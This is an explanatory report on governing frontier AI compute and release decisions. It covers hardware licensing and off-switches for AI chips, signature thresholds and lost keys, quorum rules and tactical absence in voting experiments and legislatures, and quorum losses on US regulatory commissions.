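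Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each controlling an essential operation. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block halts its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Each licence fits only one random number, so the owner cannot reuse it. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

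A chip's owner controls what information reaches it, and so could intercept an order to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore consider the only reliable remote off-switch to be an expiring licence, which stops the chip unless it is renewed. An uncooperative owner can likewise keep a veto from reaching the chip, but cannot forge a required signature.

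Their own design, flexHEG, encloses the chip and a second processor in a tamper-proof case. The second processor can inspect what goes in and out and enforce rules. It could require signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments before a large training run starts.

A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes how governments might update those rules. In its basic version, every approving government must sign each update, which expires after perhaps three months. If no update replaces it, the chips lock. One government could extract concessions by refusing to sign, or find a way around the controls on its own chips and then disable everybody else's. The report discusses this as veto power, but it is a required signature, because a government can lock the chips by doing nothing.

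The report's main remedy is to let a majority extend the current rules. This removes the threat of a lockout, but a government can then keep an old rule in force by refusing to sign a stricter one, so the most risk-tolerant government largely sets the level of safety. With only three governments, any two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If one government alone could grant extensions, it might sign a stricter update in public and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres.

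Another option is to accept the lockout, so that AI development continues only with everyone's consent. According to the report, this is more feasible if research chips can be separated from the chips that run existing models. A government's refusal would then stop new training runs without shutting down services that people already use.

#### What engineers have built

No government or company has built a chip-licensing system that requires several parties to sign before a training run can start. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found no prototype of this one. The review rates it "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question. It rates off-switches inside chips one level higher, as plausible designs that still need research.

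*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate built in front of an AI accelerator on a small reconfigurable chip. A separate circuit board approves each job, and the gate checks the whole job and marks the approval as used before the accelerator starts. In tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 jobs with a valid approval and stopped all 14,700 jobs that were altered copies or repeats. It added about ten microseconds to each start.

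This is good evidence that hardware can enforce an approval and limit it to one use. But each job was a single matrix multiplication, and the model needed 210 of them for one pass. One authority approved the jobs with one secret key, so the tests did not cover joint approval. They also did not cover a cluster of thousands of frontier chips. The design also relies on trusted control of the key and of the gate's reset, which erases the record of used approvals.

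Control of the licence-signing key matters more than membership of the panel. *Resourced Authority* (2026) treats whoever holds the key as the governing authority, and suggests that a regulator, an escrow agent or a threshold of stakeholder representatives could hold it. If seven overseers vote but one engineer at the developer keeps the key, the hardware enforces the engineer's decision.

Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block every day. That is two billion licences a day, so a server would have to sign them. If the server keeps signing until the overseers tell it to stop, their silence lets the run continue, which turns the required signature back into a veto. To avoid this, the server's own permission to sign should expire unless k overseers renew it.

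### Lost keys

When a joint decision requires every keyholder, one missing key can stop it. The International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, so that two could not collude to read the votes. The association evidently thought collusion a greater risk than locking itself out, as heise online's *WTF* observed. One trustee lost his share, and the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Turner reported that the association replaced the trustee for the rerun and adopted a threshold of two out of three.

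The table shows what a panel gains and loses by changing the threshold. The last column assumes that each overseer is reachable with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Keys the panel can lose | Keys a thief needs | Chance that enough overseers are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 90% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 51% |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 97% |
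| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 85% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 21% |

Losing a key is worse than an absence because the key does not come back. A panel that needs five of seven signatures and loses two keys needs all five remaining members to sign every time. It should therefore replace lost keys immediately and decide in advance who can authorise replacements. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, in case an attacker tries to disable the chips by destroying the keys. But anyone who can use an overseer's backup can cast that overseer's vote, so the developer should not hold it.

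### Emergencies

A licence stops a run only when it expires. If the overseers discover a danger at a random moment during a three-month licence, the chips can keep running for another six or seven weeks on average. With a two-day licence, the average is one day. Even then, three members must refuse to renew the licence if the threshold for renewal is five of seven.

Short licences make accidental shutdowns more likely. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection, and delivering them by satellite or on physical storage devices in an emergency. In Petrie's design, each block's allowance also resets to zero when the chip loses power, so after a power cut a data centre would need new licences even if the old ones had days left. The overseers would therefore have to be reachable at short notice.

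FlexHEG's designers suggest that chips with expired licences could fall back to a baseline set of rules that still allows small computations and running models already approved as safe. This would limit the harm from an unreachable signatory, but it would be technically very difficult, and the designers expect that early versions might not include it. An emergency key that overrides the panel would be simpler to build, but its holder could approve any training run alone.

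## Whether people stay away on purpose

An attendance quorum can reward opponents for staying away, but they may not notice the reward, or may notice it and attend anyway. An overseer who expects to lose and has other work to do may also skip a meeting to save a day, even if the absence does nothing to block the release. A better quorum rule can remove the tactical reason for staying away, but it doesn't reduce the effort of attending. Researchers disagree about approval quorums mostly because some of their models leave out that effort.

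### When voting is free

Maniquet and Morelli model a large referendum in which voting costs nothing and nobody knows exactly how many people will be able to vote. Some citizens favour a reform, some oppose it, and the rest are indifferent and abstain. Those with a preference consider when one more vote would change the result.

An approval quorum gives nobody a tactical reason to stay away, and voting is free, so opponents and supporters all vote.

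Under an attendance quorum, an opponent's best choice depends on what the other opponents do. If they all stay home, a single no vote cannot defeat the reform but might complete the quorum. A complete boycott is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Sometimes there is also an equilibrium in which all the opponents vote.

A boycott can block a proposal that most people with an opinion want, and it can also let through one that most of them oppose. Suppose the panel of seven has an attendance quorum of three, and three overseers favour a release while four oppose it. If everyone attends, the release fails by three votes to four. If the four opponents stay away, hoping the meeting will fall short of the quorum, the three supporters meet it by themselves and approve the release. A quorum of four prevents this, because supporters who can meet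 it by themselves are a majority of the panel.

Maniquet and Morelli then consider a designer who does care about participation and wants a reform to pass only if most people with an opinion favour it and enough people have an opinion. Even for this designer, an approval quorum achieves the aim in more situations than an attendance quorum set at the same number. Suppose the threshold is 30% of the electorate, with 35% in favour and 45% opposed. The designer wants the reform to fail, since opponents outnumber supporters. It would fail under an approval quorum, because everyone votes, but it could pass under an attendance quorum if the opponents boycott.

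Under the theorem's demanding standard, a rule fails if any equilibrium gives the wrong result, even when another gives the right one. If the threshold is half the electorate, the two rules do equally well. An approval quorum also has its own failures by this designer's standard. If 20% of the electorate is in favour and 15% against, the designer wants the reform to pass, but the reform cannot get the required yes votes from 30% of the electorate.

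### When voting takes effort

In *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (2023), Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko assume that every voter faces the same cost of voting and work out what groups of seven and ten would do. They consider the assumption that voting has no cost crucial to Maniquet and Morelli's main result. That view is easier to reconcile than it seems with Maniquet and Morelli's own conclusion, in an extension, that voting costs "do not change the picture".

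Let D be the probability that an opponent's no vote defeats a proposal that would otherwise pass, and C the probability that it causes a proposal to pass that would otherwise fail. Attending is worthwhile for the opponent if D − C is greater than the burden of attending, measured as a share of what blocking the proposal is worth to them.

The table applies this to the panel of seven, still assuming that each of the other six attends with probability 0.8 and, if present, votes yes with probability 0.7.

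| Rule | D | C | When an opponent should attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance quorum of 4 | 12.1% | 2.8% | If the cost is below 9.3% |
| Attendance quorum of 5 | 12.1% | 16.0% | Never, even if attending is free |
| Approval quorum of 3 | 12.1% | 0% | If the cost is below 12.1% |
| Approval quorum of 4 | 0% | 0% | Only if attending costs nothing |

Pauly's theorem concerns only the result of the vote, so taking the effort of voting into account does not contradict it. Under an approval quorum, C is zero, but an opponent may still get the same result with less effort by staying away.

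Vorobyev and colleagues find that when an approval quorum exceeds half the number of voters, opponents stay at home in every equilibrium because their votes cannot change the outcome. An approval quorum of four on a panel of seven is in this range. They also prove that once all the opponents stay at home, supporters behave the same way under an approval quorum as under an attendance quorum with the same threshold, because both rules then count only yes votes.

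Absence is riskier under a lower approval quorum, because the opponents' votes could have changed the result. If the quorum is three, four opponents might each stay home to save the trouble, assuming that the supporters will fall short. If all three supporters then attend, they approve a release that most of the panel opposes. Luís Aguiar-Conraria and Pedro Magalhães built the first model of costly voting with both kinds of quorum in 2010. *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) reports that their results suggested either quorum could produce such "false majorities".

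High attendance can also sustain itself. If the other six members of a seven-member panel are sure to come, one member's absence cannot break an attendance quorum of six or fewer, so a lone boycott is pointless. In the model by Vorobyev and colleagues, full turnout among seven voters is an equilibrium under an attendance quorum of two to six if the burden of attending, as a share of the value of winning, is no more than half the probability that the other six split evenly. This limit is about 16% if opinion is evenly divided, and about 9% if each voter has a 70% chance of favouring the change. The same limit applies to approval quorums of two or three. A panel with a habit of full attendance might therefore not discover that its quorum can reward absence until one member is ill and another notices that the meeting is close to falling short.

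Vorobyev and colleagues suggest an approval quorum of about half the voters, or no quorum at all, when the designer does not know how much support future proposals will have. They judge rules by voters' welfare, so they count the effort opponents save by staying home as a benefit. A safety panel should give that saving little weight, because overseers are appointed so that their objections will be heard.

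### When parties bring out the vote

In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, two parties, one for a reform and one against it, spend money to get their supporters to vote. Neither knows how many supporters it has, and any division of the electorate is equally likely. The party against the reform can spend money to try to win the vote, or spend nothing and hope that turnout misses the quorum.

The next table gives their main example, in which winning is worth 4 units to each party.

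| Attendance quorum | Opposing party spends | Supporting party spends | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below about 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above about 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a quorum, half the electorate votes. That would be enough to meet a 40% quorum, but introducing one lowers expected turnout to 35%, because only the supporting party still brings people out. A 25% quorum also lowers turnout, but it makes the reform more likely to pass than having no quorum would.

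The opposing party does better by spending nothing once the quorum exceeds about 16%. If it spends 0.69, or 17% of the prize, it has a 50% chance of winning, so mobilising its voters is worth 33% of the prize after costs. If it spends nothing, it wins whenever the yes votes alone fall short of the quorum. Half the reform's supporters vote, so the yes votes are equally likely to be any share of the electorate from 0% to 50%, and have a 33% chance of falling below 16%. A higher quorum raises that chance.

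In general, the highest safe quorum is

turnout without a quorum × (1/2 − spending ÷ prize)

Spending is always positive, so the bracket is less than a half. Herrera and Mattozzi therefore advise designers to set the quorum at less than half the turnout they want. A designer aiming for 40% turnout in this example should set the quorum at about 12%.

They also report that their analysis applies to approval quorums, which seems to contradict Maniquet and Morelli. But in this model a party with a budget makes the choice, and a party that expects the reform to miss its approval quorum has no reason to pay for votes against it. Maniquet and Morelli accept that the difference between the quorums disappears if parties' efforts, rather than individuals' tactics, determine who votes.

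Applying the "less than half" rule directly to overseers would be a mistake, because the rule has more to do with campaign spending than with expert review. On a panel where 5.6 of seven members attend on average, it would set a quorum of two. The closest parallel to campaign spending is a developer that telephones friendly overseers to make sure they come, while nobody does the same for the critics.

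### Laboratory elections

In a real vote, nobody knows how the people who stayed home would have voted. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning each participant's preferences.

*Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* describes 48 rounds of voting by 144 students at the University of Heidelberg, in groups of nine. In each round the computer assigned every student to favour either change or the status quo. Students knew the odds that any member favoured change, but not the actual division. Each student then stated the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer drew a random cost from the same range, and the student voted if the cost was no higher than the offer. Members of the winning side earned 600 points. The computer chose ten rounds and paid students their average earnings from those rounds, with 600 points worth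 €30.

Some rounds had no quorum. In the others, half the groups had an attendance quorum of four and half had an approval quorum of three. Nobody could attend and abstain, so the attendance quorum was also a votes-cast quorum. The researchers chose these thresholds because both lead to the same decision in 53 of the 55 possible results for nine voters, which makes it easier to attribute any difference in turnout to incentives.

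The average student was willing to vote 54% of the time with no quorum, 47% with the approval quorum and 40% with the attendance quorum. Opponents of change accounted for the fall. An offer of zero is the clearest sign of a boycott, since a student who makes one has practically decided not to vote. Under the attendance quorum, an estimated 59% to 84% of opponents offered zero, depending on how popular they expected the change to be. The range was 22% to 41% under the approval quorum and 1% to 25% with no quorum.

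The evidence that attendance quorums are worse than approval quorums is weaker than it looks from those percentages. The researchers also compared averages for whole groups, with only eight groups for each quorum, and the difference in opponents' offers was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

#### A reward for voting

The same team, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues, later ran a similar experiment with 216 students. This time they gave everyone who voted 25 points whatever the result, to represent a sense of duty. The reward covered the cost of voting about a quarter of the time. Winning earned another 425 points. Some groups had a rejection quorum, under which four no votes defeated the change even if five people voted for it.

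The table gives opponents' average turnout.

| Expected opinion in the group | No quorum | Attendance quorum of 4 | Approval quorum of 3 | Rejection quorum (four no votes block) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority against change | 66% | 39% | 58% | 63% |
| Narrow majority against | 67% | 40% | 64% | 68% |
| Narrow majority in favour | 46% | 25% | 43% | 61% |
| Clear majority in favour | 31% | 20% | 31% | 43% |

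The attendance quorum still reduced opponents' turnout, by 11 to 27 percentage points. The approval quorum now had little effect, except when opponents expected to be a clear majority. Only the attendance quorum significantly increased outright boycotts. A modest reward for voting apparently removed most of the absence that the approval quorum had caused in the earlier experiment. The rejection quorum raised opponents' turnout when they expected to be in the minority and so had the most use for a minority's power to block.

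The researchers used these turnout rates to calculate how likely each result was for groups with a known split of opinion. Rearranging their figures shows how often each rule would go against the majority.

| Rule | Change passes though six of nine oppose it | Change passes though five oppose it | Change fails though five favour it | Change fails though six favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum | 11% | 34% | 34% | 11% |
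| Attendance quorum of 4 | 16% | 39% | 38% | 22% |
| Approval quorum of 3 | 7% | 30% | 38% | 15% |
| Rejection quorum | 4% | 19% | 52% | 20% |

The attendance quorum did worse than no quorum in every column. It made unwanted changes more likely to pass, although it is meant to protect the status quo. A plausible explanation is that the students only managed a partial boycott. In the model's most extreme equilibrium no opponent votes, but in the experiment 20% to 40% of opponents did, and a few no votes can complete the quorum without being enough to defeat the change.

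A panel that fears a dangerous release more than a needless delay would look mainly at the first two columns, where the rejection quorum does best. However, the rejection quorum would also block just over half of the proposals that a bare majority wanted (third column).

#### Boycotts when voting is free

Effort cannot explain why students stayed out in an experiment at Hokkaido University, because taking part was no harder than staying out. Hizen (2015), in *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums*, divided 78 students into groups of 13, and each group played 20 rounds. In each round, each student joined side A or side B at random, with either a 51% or a 60% chance of joining A. Students then chose 1 to take part or 0 to stay out. The instructions avoided words such as "vote" and "win" so that nobody would feel obliged to take part.

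Each member of the winning side earned 200 yen, and the losing side earned nothing. If the group missed its quorum, everyone earned 100 yen. A missed quorum therefore favored neither side, much like sending the matter to another body that is equally likely to decide either way.

| Attendance quorum, out of 13 | Rounds | Rounds that missed the quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | 48 | 0 |
| 7 | 24 | 2 |
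| 9 | 18 | 12 |
| 11 | 18 | 17 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 |

Most abstentions came from students on side B, which they expected to be the smaller side. When each student had a 60% chance of being assigned to side A, side B's turnout fell from between 70% and 90% at a quorum of five to between 10% and 30% at a quorum of seven. In those sessions, 21 of the 38 students whose behaviour Hizen could classify always took part when they were on side A, but took part on side B only if the quorum was low.

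Most boycotts at the higher quorums succeeded in making the vote invalid, but a few backfired. In three of the 120 rounds, the smaller side won because several people on the larger side wrongly assumed they were outnumbered and stayed away.

The jump in missed quorums came between a quorum of seven and a quorum of nine out of 13, or 54% and 69% of the group. In the calculations above for the panel of seven, absence becomes an opponent's better choice between a quorum of four and a quorum of five, or 57% and 71%. The payoffs were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both results are reasons not to raise an attendance quorum far above half.

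### Referendums

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães linked attendance quorums to lower turnout in a study of every referendum in current EU countries between 1970 and 2007. They found no such effect for approval quorums, according to *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, which matches the result of the experiment that rewarded voting. But countries choose their own quorum rules, and those that adopt an attendance quorum may differ in other ways that affect turnout. The data also cannot show whether the missing voters were opponents.

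Votes on local property taxes in Oregon show how often the conditions for the paradox arise. From 1997 these measures needed a turnout of 50%. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. About half of those, roughly 70, would have passed if just enough additional opponents had voted to meet the quorum. The count doesn't show how many opponents knew that voting no could help a tax pass, or stayed home for that reason.

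The evidence of intent is better in Italy, where campaigners have openly asked people not to vote. A referendum to repeal an Italian law needs a turnout of more than half the electorate. Every such referendum from 1997 to 2009 fell short of that. In 2005, when Italians voted on relaxing the law on fertility treatment and embryo research, Catholic bishops encouraged abstention. Turnout was about 25%, according to Maniquet and Morelli, and between 78% and 88% of those who voted favoured the changes.

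In June 2025 Italians voted on four questions about employment law and one about halving the ten years of residence required for citizenship. Parties in the governing coalition urged people to abstain, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to a polling station but took no ballot papers. Turnout was about 30%, so all five proposals failed. Nearly nine in ten voters supported the employment proposals, and about two thirds supported the one on citizenship.

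We can infer little from those majorities about what Italians as a whole wanted. The calls to abstain were tactical, but many people would have stayed at home without them. Turnout in Italy was below half even in the European election of 2024, when a boycott could not have blocked anything. Under an attendance quorum, people who were never going to vote help the campaign against a proposal.

Opponents have also stayed home under rules closer to an absolute majority. Referendums in Germany in 1926 and 1929 won 93.3% and 94.5% of the vote but failed because, as Herrera and Mattozzi describe it, the constitution also required a majority of eligible voters. If nearly all opponents stay away, anyone who turns up is probably a supporter, so a secret ballot does little to hide how people voted. The same could happen on a small panel, where colleagues can see who came.

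### Legislators who leave

Legislators who break a quorum usually announce their motive, so there is little doubt that they stay away on purpose. In August 2025 more than 50 Democrats left Texas to stop the state's House of Representatives from voting on new congressional districts. The House has 150 members and a quorum of two thirds, so 51 absences are enough to prevent a vote. The members stayed away for about two weeks despite fines of $500 a day and warrants for their arrest. The House passed the new map after enough of them returned.

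Republican officials sued to have some of the absent members removed from office. Kupfer (2026) reports in *Texas Supreme Court rejects attempt to expel Democrats for blocking gerrymander* that the court's May 2026 ruling ended both lawsuits.

Staying away achieved more in Oregon, where the state Senate also has a quorum of two thirds. Republican senators stayed away for six weeks in 2023 and came back after Democrats agreed to weaken bills on abortion and guns. They stayed away even though voters had recently approved a rule that bars legislators with ten or more unexcused absences from serving another term. In 2024 the Oregon Supreme Court upheld the rule against ten senators.

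These legislators left the chamber even though they had salaries, the public knew their names, and the penalties were serious. However, many of their own voters wanted them to leave, so the publicity meant to shame them also earned them support. These walkouts are also the cases that became news, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a losing minority stays and votes no.

### What carries over to a panel of overseers

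No experiment has tested a quorum on experts deciding whether to approve something dangerous. The laboratory groups of nine and 13 were about the size of a panel of five to 15 overseers, but the students were playing for small sums against people they could not talk to, and a computer had assigned them a side to support.

Paying overseers to attend should reduce the absences that merely save effort, as the small reward for voting seems to have done at Heidelberg, but it is much less likely to stop tactical ones. Opponents at Heidelberg still boycotted under the attendance quorum when they could earn a reward, and Hizen's students did so when taking part was free. A meeting fee would change a tactical decision only if it were worth more to the overseer than blocking the release, and a day's pay will not be worth that much to someone who believes the model could cause a catastrophe.

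Overseers who know each other are harder to predict. Opponents can agree to stay away together and so avoid a partial boycott that helps the other side. But colleagues who have worked together for years may expect each other to attend, and if everyone else attends, a lone opponent gains nothing by staying away. Either effect could be stronger, and the experiments don't show which because they didn't let the students communicate.

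Publishing the names of absent members probably deters some from staying away on purpose, since an overseer who misses a vote on a frontier model looks negligent. But one absence may be enough to prevent a quorum, and a single overseer can plausibly claim to be ill, which the more than 50 Texas Democrats could not all do. A public walkout could even improve the reputation of an overseer whose supporters outside the company want the release stopped.

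Another difference is that the students had opposing interests, while overseers may all want a safe release and disagree only about the evidence. Maniquet and Morelli extend their model to voters of this kind and find that some should abstain purely to serve the shared goal.

In their example, the approval quorum is 20% of the electorate. Committed supporters of the reform make up 10%, and another 5% know whether it is a good idea and vote accordingly. A further 40% would support a good reform but do not know whether this one is good. If each of these uninformed voters votes yes with probability one in five and otherwise abstains, they add eight percentage points to the yes vote. A good reform then gets 23% and passes, while a bad one gets 18% and fails, so the uninformed voters have left the decision to the informed ones.

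A panel of seven is too small for such precise margins, but an overseer who has not had time to read the safety report may still help the others more by abstaining than by guessing.

The theory, the experiments and the European data all suggest that attendance quorums keep opponents away. It is fairly credible that they would do the same on a panel of overseers, but the size of the effect is unknown. Even a low average rate of tactical absence would not be very reassuring, because staying away is useful only when attendance is close to the quorum, and those meetings may include the ones on the most contested releases.

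To check whether overseers stay away on purpose, a panel could ask each of them for a provisional view a few days before every meeting and later compare the attendance of those who leaned towards yes and those who leaned towards no. If the critics are absent more often, and mainly when the panel is short of members, deliberate absence is a likely explanation. But with only a few votes a year, the pattern could take a long time to emerge, and overseers who plan to stay away might not give an honest provisional view.

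## Absence, vacancies and deadlock on small public boards

Several small public bodies in the United States vote on whether to allow risky or contested activities or penalise rule-breakers. Some count the members present and others count the votes in favour, so they show how the rules for the panel of seven work in practice. They also have vacancies, which a full panel does not. A seat can stay empty for years, whereas an absent member is usually back within days or weeks.

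### The ethics board and its nonscientist

An institutional review board checks the ethics of research on people before it begins. Under the main federal rule, 45 CFR 46.108, more than half of the board's members must be present, including at least one "whose primary concerns are in nonscientific areas". A majority of the members present must approve the study, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. UC San Diego's training guide *Quorum* (2025) quotes this rule and the matching Food and Drug Administration rule.

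Suppose a board of seven has six scientists and one nonscientist, a chaplain. The scientists all favour a drug trial, but the chaplain thinks the consent form misleads patients. If the chaplain votes no, the board approves the trial by six votes to one, but if the chaplain walks out before the vote, the remaining six members cannot approve anything. *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025), from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, bars further votes when the nonscientist is absent until the board restores the quorum.

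Under an ordinary attendance quorum, an opponent gains by staying away only when the other members present are one short of the quorum, whereas the chaplain can block a study at any meeting by staying away. Suppose each scientist attends with probability 0.8 and, if present, votes yes with probability 0.7. The board then approves the study 59% of the time if the chaplain attends and votes no, but never if the chaplain is absent.

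A safety panel that requires a security expert or an outside member to attend would give that person the same power to block a decision by staying away. If the panel wants the person to have a veto, it should grant one openly, so that they can stay, argue and vote no. If it only wants someone with that background to hear the evidence, it needs at least two people who can fill the role. UAMS's *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance* explains that staff call in members from outside the usual group when a meeting is short of people or the regular nonscientist cannot come.

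Conflicts of interest can also prevent a vote. Under the Arkansas policy, a member who withdraws from a review because of a conflict no longer counts towards the quorum. If only four of the seven members attend, one withdrawal leaves the board unable to vote on that study. The rule is fair to the member, because staying and abstaining would have the effect of a no vote, but a board with many conflicts needs spare members.

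### Three members present, or four votes in favour

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has five seats. Under its statute, at least three members must be present for a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so two yes votes are enough when only three members attend.

A quorum of three is just high enough to allow the no-show paradox, and vacancies make it worse because the quorum stays the same. When two of the five seats are empty, any remaining member can block every decision by staying away, so an opponent of a licence never gains by attending.

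The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, counts votes in favour. It has six voting members, and the U.S. Code's *Federal Election Commission* section allows no more than three from one party. The section requires "a majority vote of the members of the Commission" for most decisions. For certain important powers it requires four affirmative votes, a majority of all six members, so opponents gain nothing by staying away.

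This rule leads to deadlock instead, because a three-to-three split between the parties blocks action even when every member attends. Annenberg Classroom's *Federal Election Commission* explains that Congress chose the structure to encourage nonpartisan decisions, and that critics blame it for gridlock. Both can be true, since a rule that stops one party from punishing the other also lets either party protect its own side.

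A fixed number of yes votes becomes harder to reach as seats empty. If each member independently favoured an action with probability 0.7, a full commission of six would reach four yes votes 74% of the time. With two seats vacant, it would reach four only 24% of the time, because all the remaining members would have to agree. Unanimity is probably even less likely than that among members of rival parties.

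### Whether an empty seat counts

The phrase "a majority vote of the members" leaves unclear whether vacant seats count. In *Commission Quorums*, Bednar and Phillips (2026) compared the rules of 76 federal commissions and found that almost half have no quorum or voting rules in their founding statutes. Where a statute has no such rules, judges can fall back on the common law, under which a majority of the members is a quorum and a majority of those present can act.

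Courts disagree about which members to count when calculating a quorum. According to Bloomberg Law's *Litigators Urged to Challenge Potentially Inquorate Agencies*, the common-law quorum stays fixed when seats become vacant. But one federal appeals court held that "a majority of the Commissioners actually in office constitutes a quorum", and a second agreed. A third held that an agency may write its own quorum rule if no statute prevents it.

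The choice matters a great deal on a board with seven seats and three vacancies. The table shows what a majority means for its four sitting members.

| Majority of | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| All seven seats | 4 | 1 |
| The four sitting members | 3 | 2 |
| Members present, if all four attend | 3 | 2 |
| Members present, if three attend | 2 | 2 |
| Members present, if one attends | 1 | 1 |

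An attendance quorum can be a majority of all seats or of sitting members. On a seven-seat board with three vacancies, the first rule requires all four sitting members to attend, so any one of them can prevent a vote by staying away. Under the second rule, three members are enough, and two of those three can then approve a release.

An authority that can dismiss board members may have a preference between requiring a majority of sitting members and requiring a majority of all seats. Suppose all seven seats are full, with three members in favour of a release and four against. If the authority wants the release, it can dismiss two opponents and leave their seats empty. The three supporters are then a majority of the five sitting members, but one short of a majority of all seats. If instead four members favour the release and three oppose it, an authority that wants to stop it can dismiss one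 supporter, and the release fails under either count. Requiring a majority of all seats therefore lets the authority block a release through dismissals, but not force one through without also appointing new members.

For a safety panel, that is a good argument for counting all seats. But under that rule, every remaining member has a veto after three vacancies, and the panel cannot approve anything after four.

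### Two members acting for five

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between employers and workers, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. At the end of 2007 it had four members, and the terms of two were about to expire. The four tried to preserve the board's authority by delegating its powers to a group of three members, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *New Process Steel, L. P. v. National Labor Relations Board*.

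One of those three was among the members about to leave. The statute allowed two members of such a group to act as its quorum, so the remaining two, Wilma Liebman and Peter Schaumber, carried on with the support of a Justice Department opinion. According to DiVito (2014), they decided almost 600 cases between 1 January 2008 and 27 March 2010.

In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for a company that had lost before the board's two remaining members. The Court rejected the government's argument that two members of a three-member group were a quorum even when there was no third member. It was also unconvinced by the argument that Congress wanted the board to be efficient. Under the ruling, the two could have acted if the third member had been absent through illness, but not once the third seat in the group was vacant.

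A labour board can decide a case again, but if a court or an arbitrator finds two years after a release that the panel had too few members to approve it, the panel cannot recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. A panel that lets a smaller group act for it should therefore state in advance whether the group can still act after losing a member.

### The commissions that lost their quorums in 2025 and 2026

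Bednar and Phillips name six commissions, including the FEC and the NLRB, among those that lost their quorums in the first six months of President Trump's second term. Many of the losses followed dismissals. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes similar losses more likely.

The NLRB lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. The Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum* reports that the board went 345 days without one and decided no cases for almost a year. The board regained its quorum in December 2025, according to Taft's *Agency Update*. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed one new member and gave another a second term, as Wiessner reported in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*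 (2026). Republicans then held three of the four occupied seats.

Two resignations and a dismissal left the FEC without a quorum in the spring of 2025, and another resignation later reduced it to two members. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that more than 300 enforcement matters had accumulated by 7 December 2026. Roughly a third were close to the five-year limit, after which the commission can no longer seek civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, who would join the two remaining Democrats. The commission would then have four members and could use its main powers only if all four agreed.

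The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can act against dangerous goods, has a quorum that depends on how many members are serving. Under *15 USC 2053*, the quorum is normally three, but it drops to two if only three members are serving. If only two are serving, they can act for six months. In May 2025 the president removed three of the five commissioners, according to Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum*. One of the remaining two then resigned, and by mid-2026 Peter Feldman was the only member.

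New commissioners took office on 19 August and 8 September 2026. The quorum was restored only with the second arrival, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), because the six months in which two members could act had run out before the first. The three commissioners the president had removed did not get their seats back. An appeals court upheld the removals in September, and a judge closed their case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

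The Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections and certifies voting machines, has no members. Under the U.S. Code's *Requiring majority approval for actions*, it can act only with the approval of at least three of its four members. One member resigned in April 2026. On 9 July the White House dismissed two others and let the remaining member resign, citing *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) reports that all four seats were still empty on 1 September. The commission also had fewer than three members from December 2010 to January 2015 and from March 2018 to February 2019.

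### What stops when a board cannot act

A board without a quorum cannot act. This blocks activities that need the board's permission, but activities that are allowed until the board intervenes can continue.

| Body | What the missing members prevented | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Approval of new studies | Nothing that needed the approval |
| FEC | Investigations, penalties and advisory opinions | Campaigns and their spending |
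| NLRB | Rulings on unfair labour practices and union elections | The conduct that workers or employers complained about |
| CPSC | Orders against dangerous products | Sales of those products |
| Election Assistance Commission | New guidelines for voting machines | Elections, and staff work under existing policies |

In 2007, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) found that the brakes of the Kazuma Meerkat 50, a small all-terrain vehicle for children, kept failing. The commission had lost its quorum after a seat stayed empty for more than six months. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Lack of quorum at the CPSC*, it could only issue a news release calling the vehicle "defective and dangerous". Congress then let the two remaining members act for another six months, but even with a quorum restored, they took no serious action against the product.

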